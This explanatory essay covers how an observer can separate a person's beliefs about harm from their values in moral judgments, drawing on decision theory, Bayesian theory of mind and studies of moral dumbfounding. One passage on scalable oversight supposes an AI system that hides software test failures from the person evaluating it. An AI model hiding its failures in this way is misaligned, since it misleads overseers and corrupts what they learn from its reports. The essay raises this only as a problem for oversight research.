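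An observer who measures both p and C can infer more. Suppose new information lowers Nora's p from 0.75 to 0.25 and her rating drops from 6 to 4. A change of 0.5 in p moved the rating by 2 points, so h is 4. Harm therefore contributed 3 of the original 6 points, and r + v contributed the other 3. Changes in p cannot show how those 3 points are split between r and v, because the formula includes only their sum.

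This calculation assumes that the information changed only p. If Nora also concluded that the rule against incest was less important than she had thought, r would have fallen too, and the observer would have overestimated h.

### Why bets do not reveal beliefs by themselves

One might try to find p by offering Nora a bet on whether the act hurt anyone. Economists often infer beliefs this way. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the method its standard foundation in 1954. The method works only if a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever happens. If its value depends on what happens, the person's utility is state-dependent, and their choices determine only the product of probability and utility.

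The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem with Savage in private correspondence. Jacques Drèze later published that correspondence, including *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), as an appendix to his own work on the subject. The resulting example concerns a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) makes Mr. Smith a surgeon with an expert opinion about her chances and works through several ways he might react to her death.

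Suppose the husband thinks his wife has an even chance of surviving the operation. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, a dollar he receives only if she survives is worth twice as much to him as a dollar he receives only if she dies. An observer who overlooks this will conclude from his bets that he puts her survival at two in three. If grief would make money worthless to him, he would see no point in a bet that paid only if she died, and the observer would conclude that he thinks her death impossible. In both cases his choices satisfy all of Savage's consistency conditions, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from them. The problem is easier to detect if grief would make him more cautious with money, because his bets would then imply different beliefs at different stakes.

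*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a similar case with numbers. A woman's husband is paralyzed and may or may not recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance of continued paralysis at 10%. But she may value money more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well, the same indifference implies a chance of 25%.

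A state s contributes μ(s)·u(s) to the value of an option, where μ(s) is the probability the person gives to the state and u(s) is the utility of what she would get in it. If we replace μ(s) with any other positive probability μ′(s) and multiply u(s) by μ(s)/μ′(s), the product stays the same, and so does every choice she makes. Moving from p = 0.75 and h = 8 to p = 0.6 and h = 10 is an example, since 8 × 0.75/0.6 = 10.

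In a reply quoted by Tsakas, Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested describing the outcomes more fully, so that "$50 and the operation failed" and "$50 and the operation succeeded" are different outcomes. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require Mr. Smith to rank impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation succeeded" even when the operation fails.

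The suffering of two strangers in a story probably has a negligible effect on how much Nora values money. State-dependence is a bigger worry when the judge has a personal stake, as a parent might if the siblings were her own children. A more basic problem with a bet on Julie and Mark is that they are fictional, so nobody could settle it. Even a perfect bet would reveal only p, and the observer would still need a change in p to find h.

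### What the observer has to hold fixed

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns for someone who makes repeated choices. If she chooses between two actions in each of ten situations, her behavior determines ten numbers. A full description of her rewards, her patience and her beliefs about what each action leads to requires 211 numbers, so the rest of the information has to come from somewhere other than her behavior.

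In the tennis study, much of it came from the assumption that servers want to win. More often, researchers assume that people's beliefs are correct, estimate the true probabilities from records of what happened, and solve for the rewards. Both strategies work for Nora in principle. If the observer knows that r and v are 0 and sees a rating of 6, he can work out that p is 0.75 if he knows that h is 8, or that h is 8 if he knows that p is 0.75.

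Neither assumption fits moral judgments well. Moral judgments have no score that shows the observer the reward, and the observer doesn't know whether Nora's belief is correct. The tennis study also gives a reason to doubt that beliefs are correct, since according to Rawat and Rust it attributes the professionals' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. If professionals misjudge their own chances, it is hard to assume that ordinary people are right about the effects of sibling incest, which few of them have had a chance to observe.

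Even an observer who knows an AI's reward may be unable to tell what it believes or predict what it will do in a new setting. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers AI agents whose rewards the observer can record and whose beliefs about the effects of their own decisions are accurate in the setting where he watches them. In its main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen, but they would lead the AI to prefer different treatments if patients began taking a second drug that fixed their blood pressure. The AI's own estimate of a given treatment's average advantage could lie anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8, where utility runs from 0 to 1. The paper also reports a proof that nobody can infer an AI's perception of harm from its behavior alone.

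Decision theorists have looked for assumptions that are easier to defend. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) set out to derive probabilities and utilities together without requiring that preferences be alike in different states. Baccelli favors an approach based on one of their theorems, in which Mr. Smith chooses between hypothetical lotteries with a stated probability for each outcome, including his wife's survival. Because these probabilities are given, his choices reveal only his utilities. The observer can then divide the utilities out of his real bets to find his beliefs.

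A researcher could apply this to Nora by asking her how wrong the act would be if it had a 20% chance of hurting someone, and then if it had a 70% chance. Ratings of 1.6 and 5.6 would imply that h is 8 and that r + v is 0. Her original rating of 6 would then imply that p is 0.75, without anyone asking her what she believes. The method works only if she judges as if she believed the stated chances. Baccelli points out that the hypothetical lotteries make a person compare prospects across conflicting sets of beliefs, which no real choice requires. Readers of the sibling story also often don't accept its stipulations. If Nora ignored the stated chances and used her own, she would answer 6 both times, as would someone with a rule or a terminal objection worth 6 points.

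Drèze studied people who can influence the event. An observer could ask how much Nora would pay for counseling that made harm to the siblings less likely. If she would pay a lot for a small reduction in the risk, h must be high. The approach doesn't work for Mr. Smith, who has no influence on the operation, and Tsakas notes that it cannot deal with events that have already happened. This rules out Nora's case too, because whatever happened to Julie and Mark is over by the time she hears about them.

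Tsakas proposes adding a second event, which he calls a proxy, that the person has no separate reason to care about. Imagine that the paralyzed husband joins a drug trial in which a coin toss decides whether he gets the drug or a placebo. His wife knows about the toss but not the result. An experimenter offers her bets on which one he got. Some bets count only if he recovers, and the others count only if he does not. Within each set his health is settled, so a dollar is worth the same to her whichever bet she wins, and her choices reveal what she believes. Suppose she would give a recovered husband a 60% chance of having had the drug, and a paralyzed one 20%. The overall chance of the drug is 50%, so she must put his recovery at 75%, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. She therefore gives him a 60% chance of recovering on the placebo, which is also the chance she would have given him without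 any trial.

Tsakas says that this still depends on an assumption. Once the wife knows how her husband is, she must not mind whether he took the drug. That is much easier to believe than that she doesn't care how he is. A proxy for Nora would have to be a fact that changes the chance of harm but has no moral importance of its own. The siblings' use of contraception would not work for a judge who also disapproves of contraception.

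### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Instead of fixing the beliefs or the desires, an observer can consider many combinations of the two and ask how well each explains what the person did. Bayes' rule gives the formula:

P(belief, desire | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, the probability that the observer gave each combination before seeing the behavior.

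Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, illustrate this with Harold, a student who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly believed the library was open. But he might have been nearly certain it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway. This second explanation is more plausible if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday, and less plausible if he arrives at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the drop box. The surrounding facts determine which combination of belief and desire best explains the same walk.

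The researchers tested the idea with animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them from where the student starts. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. The best explanation is that the student likes Mexican food most and hoped to find the Mexican truck there, although it never appears. Sixteen people rated what the student wanted and what the student had believed at the outset. The full model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. In a version of the model where the student always knew where every truck was, the correlations fell to 0.67 for desires and 0.11 for beliefs.

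The sample was small, and the analysis left out 24 of the 78 trials because the task in them had confused participants. The correlations also measure agreement with people's guesses about a cartoon student, who had no real desires to check those guesses against. So the experiment shows that people infer beliefs and desires together, roughly as the formula prescribes, but not that they infer them correctly. The weaker result for beliefs is unsurprising, because a person often walks straight to what she wants, but none of her actions reveal her beliefs as directly. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, later used a similar model to infer what people perceive as well.

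Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added biases to the unknowns that the model infers. In their examples, a walker choosing among restaurants may prefer a vegetarian cafe from a distance but give in to temptation when she comes close to a donut shop. In one case, she takes a long way round to the cafe. She may be avoiding the donuts or just walking erratically. If the noodle shop on her route is closed, she may also have been heading there, unaware that it was closed. The model then links her belief about the noodle shop to her preference for it. If she was confident it was open, a strong liking for noodles best explains her route, but if she did not believe it was open, her route gives no information about how much she likes noodles.

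The same holds for p and h. If Nora is sure the siblings were fine, her rating contains no information about how much she minds harm. An observer can learn her h only from a case in which she thinks harm is possible.

A model that includes biases can also support conclusions that a simple count of choices would not. When a walker chose the donut shop twice and the vegetarian cafe once, the model of Evans and colleagues still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version without temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise. The 0.59 figure would be higher under a prior that people rarely act at random.

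These models avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result by allowing only a few kinds of planner. Their agents update beliefs sensibly, pursue what they want with some noise, and perhaps discount the future too steeply. None of the planners ignores its reward function or pursues the opposite of it. That restriction is reasonable for people looking for lunch, but it is assumed in advance rather than inferred from the walkers' behavior.

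### Updating on "no harm occurred"

The same method applies to Nora, whose condemnation of Julie and Mark could come purely from a harm belief, a learned rule or a terminal value. An observer with no reason to favor any of these explanations gives each a probability of one third. He then tells Nora that no harm occurred, and she still condemns the act.

How much he should learn from this depends on how likely each account made it. If a rule or a terminal value is behind her verdict, the news is beside the point, and she will probably persist. Call that probability 0.9, leaving some room for people who give way to please the questioner. If she was worried only about harm and accepts the news, she should mostly stop condemning. Call the probability that she persists 0.1, to allow for stubbornness and misunderstanding. The harm-belief account then falls to

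0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 5%,

and the other two rise to about 47% each.

But Nora may not accept the news. If she privately thinks that such things always end badly, she will go on condemning the act out of concern for the siblings. Suppose disbelief is common enough that someone with a harm belief would persist with probability 0.8. The harm-belief account then stands at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 31%,

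barely below where it started. Her answer was the same in both cases. The observer's conclusion differs only because he has a different view of whether she believed him.

Let d be the chance that a person with a harm belief rejects the assurance. Suppose she persists with probability 0.9 if she rejects it and 0.1 if she accepts it. Her overall probability of persisting is then 0.1 + 0.8d.

| Chance that she rejects the assurance (d) | Probability that she persists, given a harm belief | Harm-belief account if she persists | Harm-belief account if she stops |
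|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 14% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22% | 71% |
| 0.875 | 0.8 | 31% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 33% | 33% |

When disbelief in the assurance is common, a change of mind is better evidence than persistence. If seven in eight people with harm beliefs reject the assurance, persistence barely changes the probability of the harm-belief account, while stopping raises it from 33% to 50%. The table also shows that even modest disbelief weakens the test a lot. If a quarter of people with harm beliefs reject the assurance, the probability of the harm-belief account after persistence is 14%, nearly three times what it would be if everyone accepted the assurance.

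Repeating the test with ten such stories is likely to help only a little, because Nora's answers are unlikely to be independent. If she distrusts one assurance that incest did no harm, she probably distrusts all ten, and the tenth answer adds almost nothing to the first. If her answers were independent, and she had a 0.8 chance of persisting with a harm belief each time, condemning the characters in all ten stories would lower the probability of the harm-belief account to about 13%.

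The starting probabilities matter too. An observer who was at first 80% sure that Nora was worried about harm, and split the rest evenly, would still be 31% sure after she persisted, even if he knew that she had fully accepted the news.

None of these calculations changes the relative probability of a rule and a terminal value. Nora's persistence has a probability of 0.9 under either, so the two stay at even odds whether or not she accepts the assurance. If the observer had started out thinking a rule three times as likely as a terminal value, he would still think so afterwards. This is the Bayesian counterpart of r and v entering the formula only as a sum. Evidence can separate the two only if it is more likely under one than the other, and Nora's response to news about harm is equally likely under both.

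The three pure accounts also leave out mixtures. Suppose harm and a rule each contribute 3 points to Nora's rating, and she calls an act wrong whenever the total exceeds 2. Once she is fully reassured that the act is harmless, the total falls to 3, and she still calls it wrong. An observer who hears only the verdict counts this as evidence against a harm belief, even though her rating has fallen by half. Ratings are therefore more useful than yes-or-no verdicts.

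### When the observer is wrong about the judge's beliefs

Suppose Nora cares only about harm, with p at 0.75 and h at 8, but the true chance of harm in cases like this one is 0.05. An observer who knows h and assumes her beliefs are accurate calculates that harm accounts for 0.4 of her 6 points. He attributes the other 5.6 to a rule or a terminal objection. A helper who trusts him will then prevent harmless acts on her behalf, leaving people like Julie and Mark somewhat worse off, even though she only wanted nobody to get hurt.

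If the observer instead assumes that rules and terminal objections play no part, he has to attribute the whole rating to harm and concludes that h is 120. Nora then appears to mind harm fifteen times as much as she does, and a helper would go to far too much trouble to spare her small risks. The observer can also make the opposite mistake. If Nora has a terminal objection worth 6 points and no worry about harm, an observer who takes her p to be 0.75 may conclude that h is 8 and that she is merely misinformed. A helper would then expect the facts to change her mind, and might feel entitled to ignore her objection when they didn't.

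Each of these accounts fits the rating of 6 perfectly, and their predictions differ only when p changes. Methods that learn directly from records of behavior, without an explicit model of beliefs, have the same problem because, as Rawat and Rust point out, they implicitly assume correct beliefs.

Engineers who train AI systems on human judgments face the same problem, because the person judging may have seen only part of what the system did. For example, an evaluator might approve a piece of software because she believes it passed its tests, when in fact the system hid the failures. A value learner that assumes she knew about the failures will infer that she doesn't mind them. The problem of supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check is usually called *scalable oversight*. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Lang and Forré model what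 the evaluator believes the AI did. In the formula, this means the learner should use the evaluator's p, not its own. This helps only as far as the model of her beliefs is right, since an error in p leads to an error in the estimated values, as it does with Nora.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive mathematical limits on a related kind of error. They study a learner that infers rewards from people's comparisons while some relevant facts, such as a user's intentions, are hidden. The learner reconstructs these facts from what it observes, using an imperfect model of how they change. The error in the learned reward has three parts. One comes from having limited comparisons and vanishes as their number grows. Another comes from a mathematical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. The third comes from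 the faulty model of the hidden facts, and for a given model, collecting more comparisons does not remove it.

This third part can build up over time, because the learner bases each new estimate of the hidden facts on its previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the average error in the learner's beliefs after t steps is at most

c × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α),

where c reflects how wrong the model is at a single step and α how much of the old error carries over. If α is 0.5, the bound never exceeds twice c. If α is 0.9, it can approach ten times c. For α of 1 or more the theorem gives no guarantee, and α stays below 1 only if the hidden situation forgets its past quickly enough. A user's mood might, but a settled intention might not.

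The beliefs in this theorem are the learner's own estimates of the hidden facts, so the theorem does not directly cover a judge who is herself mistaken, but the formula for C suggests that the same lesson applies to her. If an observer wrongly assumes that Nora's p is 0.05, a thousand more ratings will average out her day-to-day inconsistency and leave him very confident that 5.6 points of her condemnation have nothing to do with harm. To correct the mistake, he needs a better estimate of what she believes.

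## Measuring whether people believe the act is harmful

An observer can ask Nora for her p, but "Was anyone harmed?" is a poor question because she has just read in the story that nobody was, and she may simply repeat that. He will learn more by asking several narrower questions at a different time from the moral question.

### What to ask

Each stipulation needs its own question. Nora may accept that the contraception worked but doubt that the siblings grew closer, and that doubt gives her a reason to condemn them. People may also have several kinds of harm in mind. *Disgusting but Harmless* (2011) reports that people presumed three types of harm in a taboo violation that supposedly hurt nobody. Some of these beliefs are embarrassing to admit. In the story about the woman who eats part of a cadaver, people could believe that she harms the dead person, and an observer who never asks about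 that person will miss the belief. Royzman and colleagues cite a study in which even students who thought that consciousness ends at death tended to say that a man killed in a car crash knew he was dead.

The observer should also ask how risky people think the act was. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he could have killed someone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, point out that Julie and Mark could not have known that they would be fine either. Suppose Nora accepts that they came to no harm but thinks they ran a one-in-four risk of ruining their relationship. She gives actual harm a probability of 0, but assuring her that things turned out fine won't lower her estimate of the risk they took. If she condemns people for running risks, the p in the formula should be 0.25.

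Nora's answers about whether the act is wrong and whether it is harmful can influence each other if the observer asks the two questions close together. Right after condemning the siblings, she may report a belief in harm to justify herself. If the harm question comes first, it may make her think of harm. Waiting several weeks between the questions reduces both problems. Asking different people the two questions avoids both, but then the observer learns only about the group, not about Nora.

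He also needs to know whether she thinks breaking a moral norm can be wrong when it hurts nobody. If she does, she can condemn the siblings even if p is 0, and he should expect r + v to be above 0.

Even the moral question can be ambiguous. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) distinguishes between judging what a norm permits, judging that an act is morally wrong, and rating how bad something is. In one study he describes, the thief was the respondent's mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how bad people rated the theft, but not how wrong they rated it. Nora could take "Was it OK?", the usual question about Julie and Mark, as a request for her own verdict or for the rule in her society.

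### How believable the story is

Royzman and colleagues asked such questions in three studies of undergraduates. In Study 1, 24 students read the story and rated from 0 to 100 how believable they found four claims. The researchers did not ask them whether the siblings had done wrong.

| Claim | Mean believability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They will keep it a secret | 83 | 72 to 94 |
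| They will never do it again | 37 | 26 to 48 |
| It will not damage their relationship or how they feel about each other | 25 | 12 to 38 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 | 9 to 31 |

Every student rated at least one of the claims at 40 or less, and 16 of the 24 rated at least one at 10 or less. The students also said whether, in the real world, the act would have a good effect, a bad effect or no effect on the siblings' lives, and how confident they were. The average answer was −68 on a scale from −100 (certainly bad) to +100 (certainly good).

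The sample was one small class, but even the upper ends of the intervals for the last two claims are well below 50. The students doubted the particular claims that were supposed to make the act harmless, and their high rating for secrecy shows that they were not just dismissing everything in an unpleasant story.

However, a believability of 20 does not mean that p is 0.8, because a reader may find it hard to believe that nothing bad would follow and still expect only some embarrassment. To estimate p better, the observer could ask Nora to imagine a hundred pairs of siblings who did the same thing and say how many would be seriously worse off ten years later. Without the word "seriously", her answer could cover anything from mild awkwardness to suicide.

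We should expect stipulations to fail. Royzman and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Anderson, Lepper and Ross, who showed some people cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others cases suggesting that they make worse ones. Even after the experimenters completely discredited the cases, people went on judging almost as if the link were real. Readers of the sibling story would have to set aside a lifetime of evidence about families because of one sentence about a special secret.

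### Why people drop reasons they still hold

Study 2 tested a possible defense of the original dumbfounding interviews, that the experimenter's arguments removed these doubts. The researchers interviewed 28 students one at a time, using a version of the story in which the siblings also had no regrets, and 21 said the act was not OK.

These 21 then chose their reasons from a booklet. The options were that the act would harm the siblings or people close to them, that it could have harmed either, that inbreeding is dangerous, or that the participant had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. They could also add their own reasons. The interviewer next played devil's advocate. He went through the contraception, the consent and the secrecy, and concluded that it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur." Then he asked for the verdict and the reasons again.

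None of the 19 students who heard this speech changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they chose from the list fell from about 2 to 0.3. In all, 15 of the 21 students chose the option of having no strong reason, 13 of them after the speech. By the usual signs, they were dumbfounded. The interviewer then asked what the students could believe. None of the 21 could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe that it would leave the relationship unharmed.

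The students also gave up reasons that the speech had not refuted. If the siblings took a risk, a good outcome does not change that, and a norm against incest does not depend on the outcome. Of the 17 students who had given such reasons, 15 withdrew at least one. Ten had appealed to the norm in their own words, and 7 of them ended up saying that they had no strong reason.

When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of the students, all of them agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons about harm. Six could not explain why they had. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. This seems a natural interpretation of the speech. If a geometry teacher says two lines are parallel, a student who keeps questioning it is being difficult, even if the lines on the board clearly converge. The interview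 changed what students were willing to say about harm but left their beliefs about it largely unchanged. Royzman and colleagues compare the resulting admissions to false confessions.

The students explained their answers to a researcher who had just caught them in a contradiction, so their explanations may reflect at least as much pressure as the answers themselves. Their responses to the belief questions are better evidence, although they gave them only minutes after the verdict.

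The two belief questions also differed in how well they distinguished the students who condemned the siblings from the seven who did not. Nearly all the students doubted that there would be no bad consequences, including five of those seven. Only one of the seven doubted that the relationship would survive, compared with 19 of the 21 who condemned the act. Asking only about consequences would have revealed almost nothing about why the two groups disagreed.

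Nobody who condemned the act in Study 2 fully accepted the assurance that it was harmless, so d, the chance that a person who believes the act is harmful rejects that assurance, was close to 1. An observer would then learn nothing from Nora's persistence.

### Who has no reason left

In Study 3, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reasons left for condemning the siblings' act. They gave 53 students three surveys over six weeks. In the first, the students said whether the act was OK, and 68% said it was not. Four weeks later, they said whether breaking an established moral norm for fun is inherently wrong or wrong only if it hurts someone, then reread the story and answered the two belief questions. Two weeks after that, they reported their disgust at the story and filled in scales measuring how much they wanted to appear consistent and to make a good impression.

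Only 14 of the 53 believed that the act was harmless and also thought that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable. Ten of these 14 had no objection to what the siblings did. The researchers interviewed the other four, who had condemned it. One changed her verdict. Another decided that harmless norm-breaking could be wrong after all. A third said he had used "not OK" to mean only that society disapproves, an ambiguity one would expect from Malle's distinction. The fourth admitted that his answers conflicted but kept them all. Only he met the full original definition of dumbfounding, which also requires the person to be stubborn and puzzled.

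This is the source of the estimate of 1 in 53, or 1.9%. The researchers add that it does not differ significantly from zero, which is an odd thing to test, since one real case shows that the rate is above zero. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as 10%. The denominator also matters, because most of the 53 had a reason or did not condemn the act, and so could not have qualified as dumbfounded. Of the 14 who lacked both reasons, 4 (29%) had condemned it at first, compared with about 82% of the other 39. This difference is more useful than the 1.9% to an observer trying to explain condemnation.

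Doubt about the relationship predicted condemnation better than disgust did, and only doubt remained a significant predictor when the researchers entered both into one analysis. The students' beliefs were also unrelated to their wish to appear consistent or make a good impression, which makes it less likely that they invented the doubt to fit their earlier verdict. But the comparison put disgust at a disadvantage. The researchers measured it six weeks after the verdict, with questions about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, and many people feel disgust without having these physical reactions.

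When the researchers asked students who had called norm-breaking inherently wrong for a further reason, 70.8% cited bad consequences in general. These students may be close to rule utilitarianism, defending the taboo for its general effects, so calling norm-breaking inherently wrong does not show that they have a terminal value. The belief questions miss this reasoning because they cover harm to Julie, Mark and the people around them, but not the harm that would follow if people in general stopped observing the rule.

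The percentage is less reliable than its decimal place implies. Asking people for a deeper reason encourages them to mention consequences, since "it just is" has already failed to satisfy the questioner. The paper's first author was one of the two people who classified the answers, and the two agreed on 82% before discussing the rest.

### Perceived risk and disgust

Stanley and colleagues recruited larger samples online. In Experiment 1, 238 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that there could have been harmful consequences, and then how wrong the act was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for Julie and Mark and 0.42 for Jennifer, the woman who eats human flesh. The researchers made Julie and Mark first cousins in this version to avoid having nearly everyone choose the harshest rating.

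Experiments 2a (205 people) and 2b (200 people) added ratings of disgust and other emotions. In the table, the first two columns of figures are the published correlations with wrongness. The last two are the correlations that remain when the other factor is held constant, calculated from the published figures.

| Story | Risk | Disgust | Risk, disgust constant | Disgust, risk constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
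| Julie and Mark, as cousins | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Jennifer and the cadaver | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| A man and his grandmother | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| A hiker and a dead coyote | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Siblings who share an apartment | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Siblings who kiss once | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The researchers emphasize that perceived risk correlates with condemnation in every story. But disgust correlates more strongly in five of the six, and its correlation keeps most of its strength when risk is held constant. This is almost the reverse of what Royzman and colleagues found. In their study, the gap between surveys may have weakened the correlation between disgust and condemnation. In this study, people rated everything within minutes, which may have inflated all the correlations.

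*Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, by Schein, Ritter and Gray, reports three studies in which perceived harm accounts for the link between disgust and condemnation, in many cases completely. In Stanley and colleagues' data, it accounts for only part of the link. This may be because how harmful an act seems reflects both p and h, whereas Stanley and colleagues asked only about likelihood. Their question was also loosely worded. Almost anything *could* have harmful consequences, so someone who answered 6 out of 7 may have thought harm was likely or just easy to imagine.

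None of these correlations shows whether the belief in harm or the condemnation comes first. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018) allows that people who already condemn an act may look for harm in it. In a further experiment by Stanley and colleagues, reminders of possible harms made judgments slightly harsher. The next section covers that experiment along with other causal tests.

People may also condemn an act for a reason that involves no harm. Guglielmo (2018), in *Unfounded dumbfounding*, argues that purity as well as harm undermines the evidence for dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a questionnaire Haidt later helped to develop lets people endorse the principle that nobody should do disgusting things, even if no one is harmed. In the 2000 interviews, however, the experimenter told students that being disgusting does not make an act wrong, which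 ruled out purity as a reason before a student could offer it.

Purity stories may also misrepresent moral judgment as a whole. *Moral judgment as information processing*, an earlier review by Guglielmo, notes that people find it hard to justify disgust but not anger. It cites a study of harmful acts in which most people failed to justify their judgments on one of three moral principles but not on the other two, where failure rates were as low as 19%.

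### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

Royzman and colleagues treated a student as having a reason if she agreed with it when they suggested it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), object that people agree with many reasons that played no part in their decision. In their example, John suggests a swim, and Pat says no because changing and drying off is too much effort. John then remembers that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. The crowd is a good reason not to go, and Pat accepts it, but he had already decided before John mentioned it.

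In the formula, a reader like Pat has a high p and an h near zero. She expects the siblings to suffer, but that is not why she condemns them, so measuring p alone cannot show whether harm affects her verdict.

To find out how often this happens, McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies with 723 people in total. Participants chose between Royzman's two statements about norms, read the sibling story, judged it and typed a reason. After some counterarguments, they read that the siblings' behavior "did not harm anyone" and had to say how it could be wrong. They could answer that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted participants who chose the last answer as dumbfounded. Participants then answered Royzman's two belief questions.

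McHugh and colleagues then compared rules for deciding who had a reason and should therefore be excluded. Royzman's rule counts people as having a reason if they doubt that the act was harmless or agree that harmless norm-breaking is wrong. The new rule also requires them to have typed that reason themselves when asked to explain their judgment of the story. In Studies 2 and 3, a stricter version counted harm as a person's reason only if they applied it consistently. The researchers checked this by asking about boxing, contact sports such as rugby, and activities that could harm the people taking part.

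| People who said the act was wrong but couldn't think of a reason | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Left after Royzman's rule | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Left if a reason must also be typed | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| Left if harm must also be applied consistently | not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

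The two teams' data conflict less than their conclusions do. Under Royzman's rule, 11 of the 723 participants (1.5%) count as dumbfounded, close to the 1.9% in his own study. If participants must also have typed a reason to count as having it, the figure rises to 69 (9.5%). Most of the disagreement comes from the definition of having a reason, and some from whether the percentage is based on all participants or only those who remain after exclusions.

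McHugh and colleagues' best argument comes from the 125 people in Study 3 who saw nothing wrong with the act. Royzman's rule excluded 66 of them (53%) on the ground that they had a reason to condemn it, although they didn't condemn it. The new rule excluded only 7 (6%). Any more lenient rule would do better on this test, so the other 377 participants matter too. Royzman's rule excluded 352 of them (93%) and the new one 201 (53%). The new rule separates the two groups better, but it may have missed reasons that many people had but didn't type.

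Part of the problem is that the belief questions are yes-or-no. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 5% chance of harm. She can truthfully say that she cannot believe the act will have no bad consequences, and under Royzman's rule she then counts as having a harm-based reason. But someone with such a small doubt might well see nothing wrong with the act. Asking for a percentage would have distinguished her from someone who thinks harm is almost certain.

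The test of consistent application is much less convincing. To pass it, people had to disapprove of boxing, rugby and anything else that might hurt the people who do it. Hardly anybody holds that principle, so only one of the 111 people in Study 2 passed. A rugby fan can condemn incest because he thinks it destroys families, which he considers worse than a rugby injury. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may have narrower harm principles, which their test cannot detect.

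They also argue that social pressure cannot fully explain dumbfounding, because their participants sat alone at a computer. That removes the fear of annoying an interviewer, but the question began by asserting that nobody was harmed, so someone who still expected harm could reasonably conclude that the researchers did not want to hear about it. Their complaint about Royzman's final interviews is fair, though. Four students were dumbfounded before a researcher pointed out their inconsistencies and one was afterwards, so pressure can also make dumbfounding disappear.

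In 2023, McHugh and colleagues gave the same forced choice to participants in China and India and to a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. On the sibling story, 17% of 42 Chinese students and 18% of 181 Indian participants said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. These figures are close to the earlier ones. For the cadaver story, the rates were 31% among the same Chinese students, 38% among 123 others and 24% in India. The 253 people in the third group read less offensive stories instead. Of those who answered, 19% said they couldn't think of a reason why it was wrong for a family to eat their dead dog, and 10% said the same about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother.

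These studies make it unlikely that the answer is peculiar to Western students, although nearly all the participants had links to a university and two of the three groups took the survey in English. They provide little evidence about p because they included no questions about harm beliefs. But the results do give a reason to think that someone who gives the dumbfounded answer about Julie and Mark could have a harm belief and be unable to defend it. In one of the other stories, a character kills a man by pushing him off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. About 26% of the Indian participants said that this was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, a larger share than gave that answer about incest. The man's death is obvious, so presumably many of them knew about the harm but could not explain why it outweighed saving five lives.

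### Signs that a belief measure has failed

The clearest sign that a measure is inadequate is that nearly everyone gives the same answer. In Royzman's Study 2, 26 of the 28 students doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. If p hardly varies between people, the observer cannot learn how strongly condemnation depends on it by comparing them, and needs a finer scale or a narrower question.

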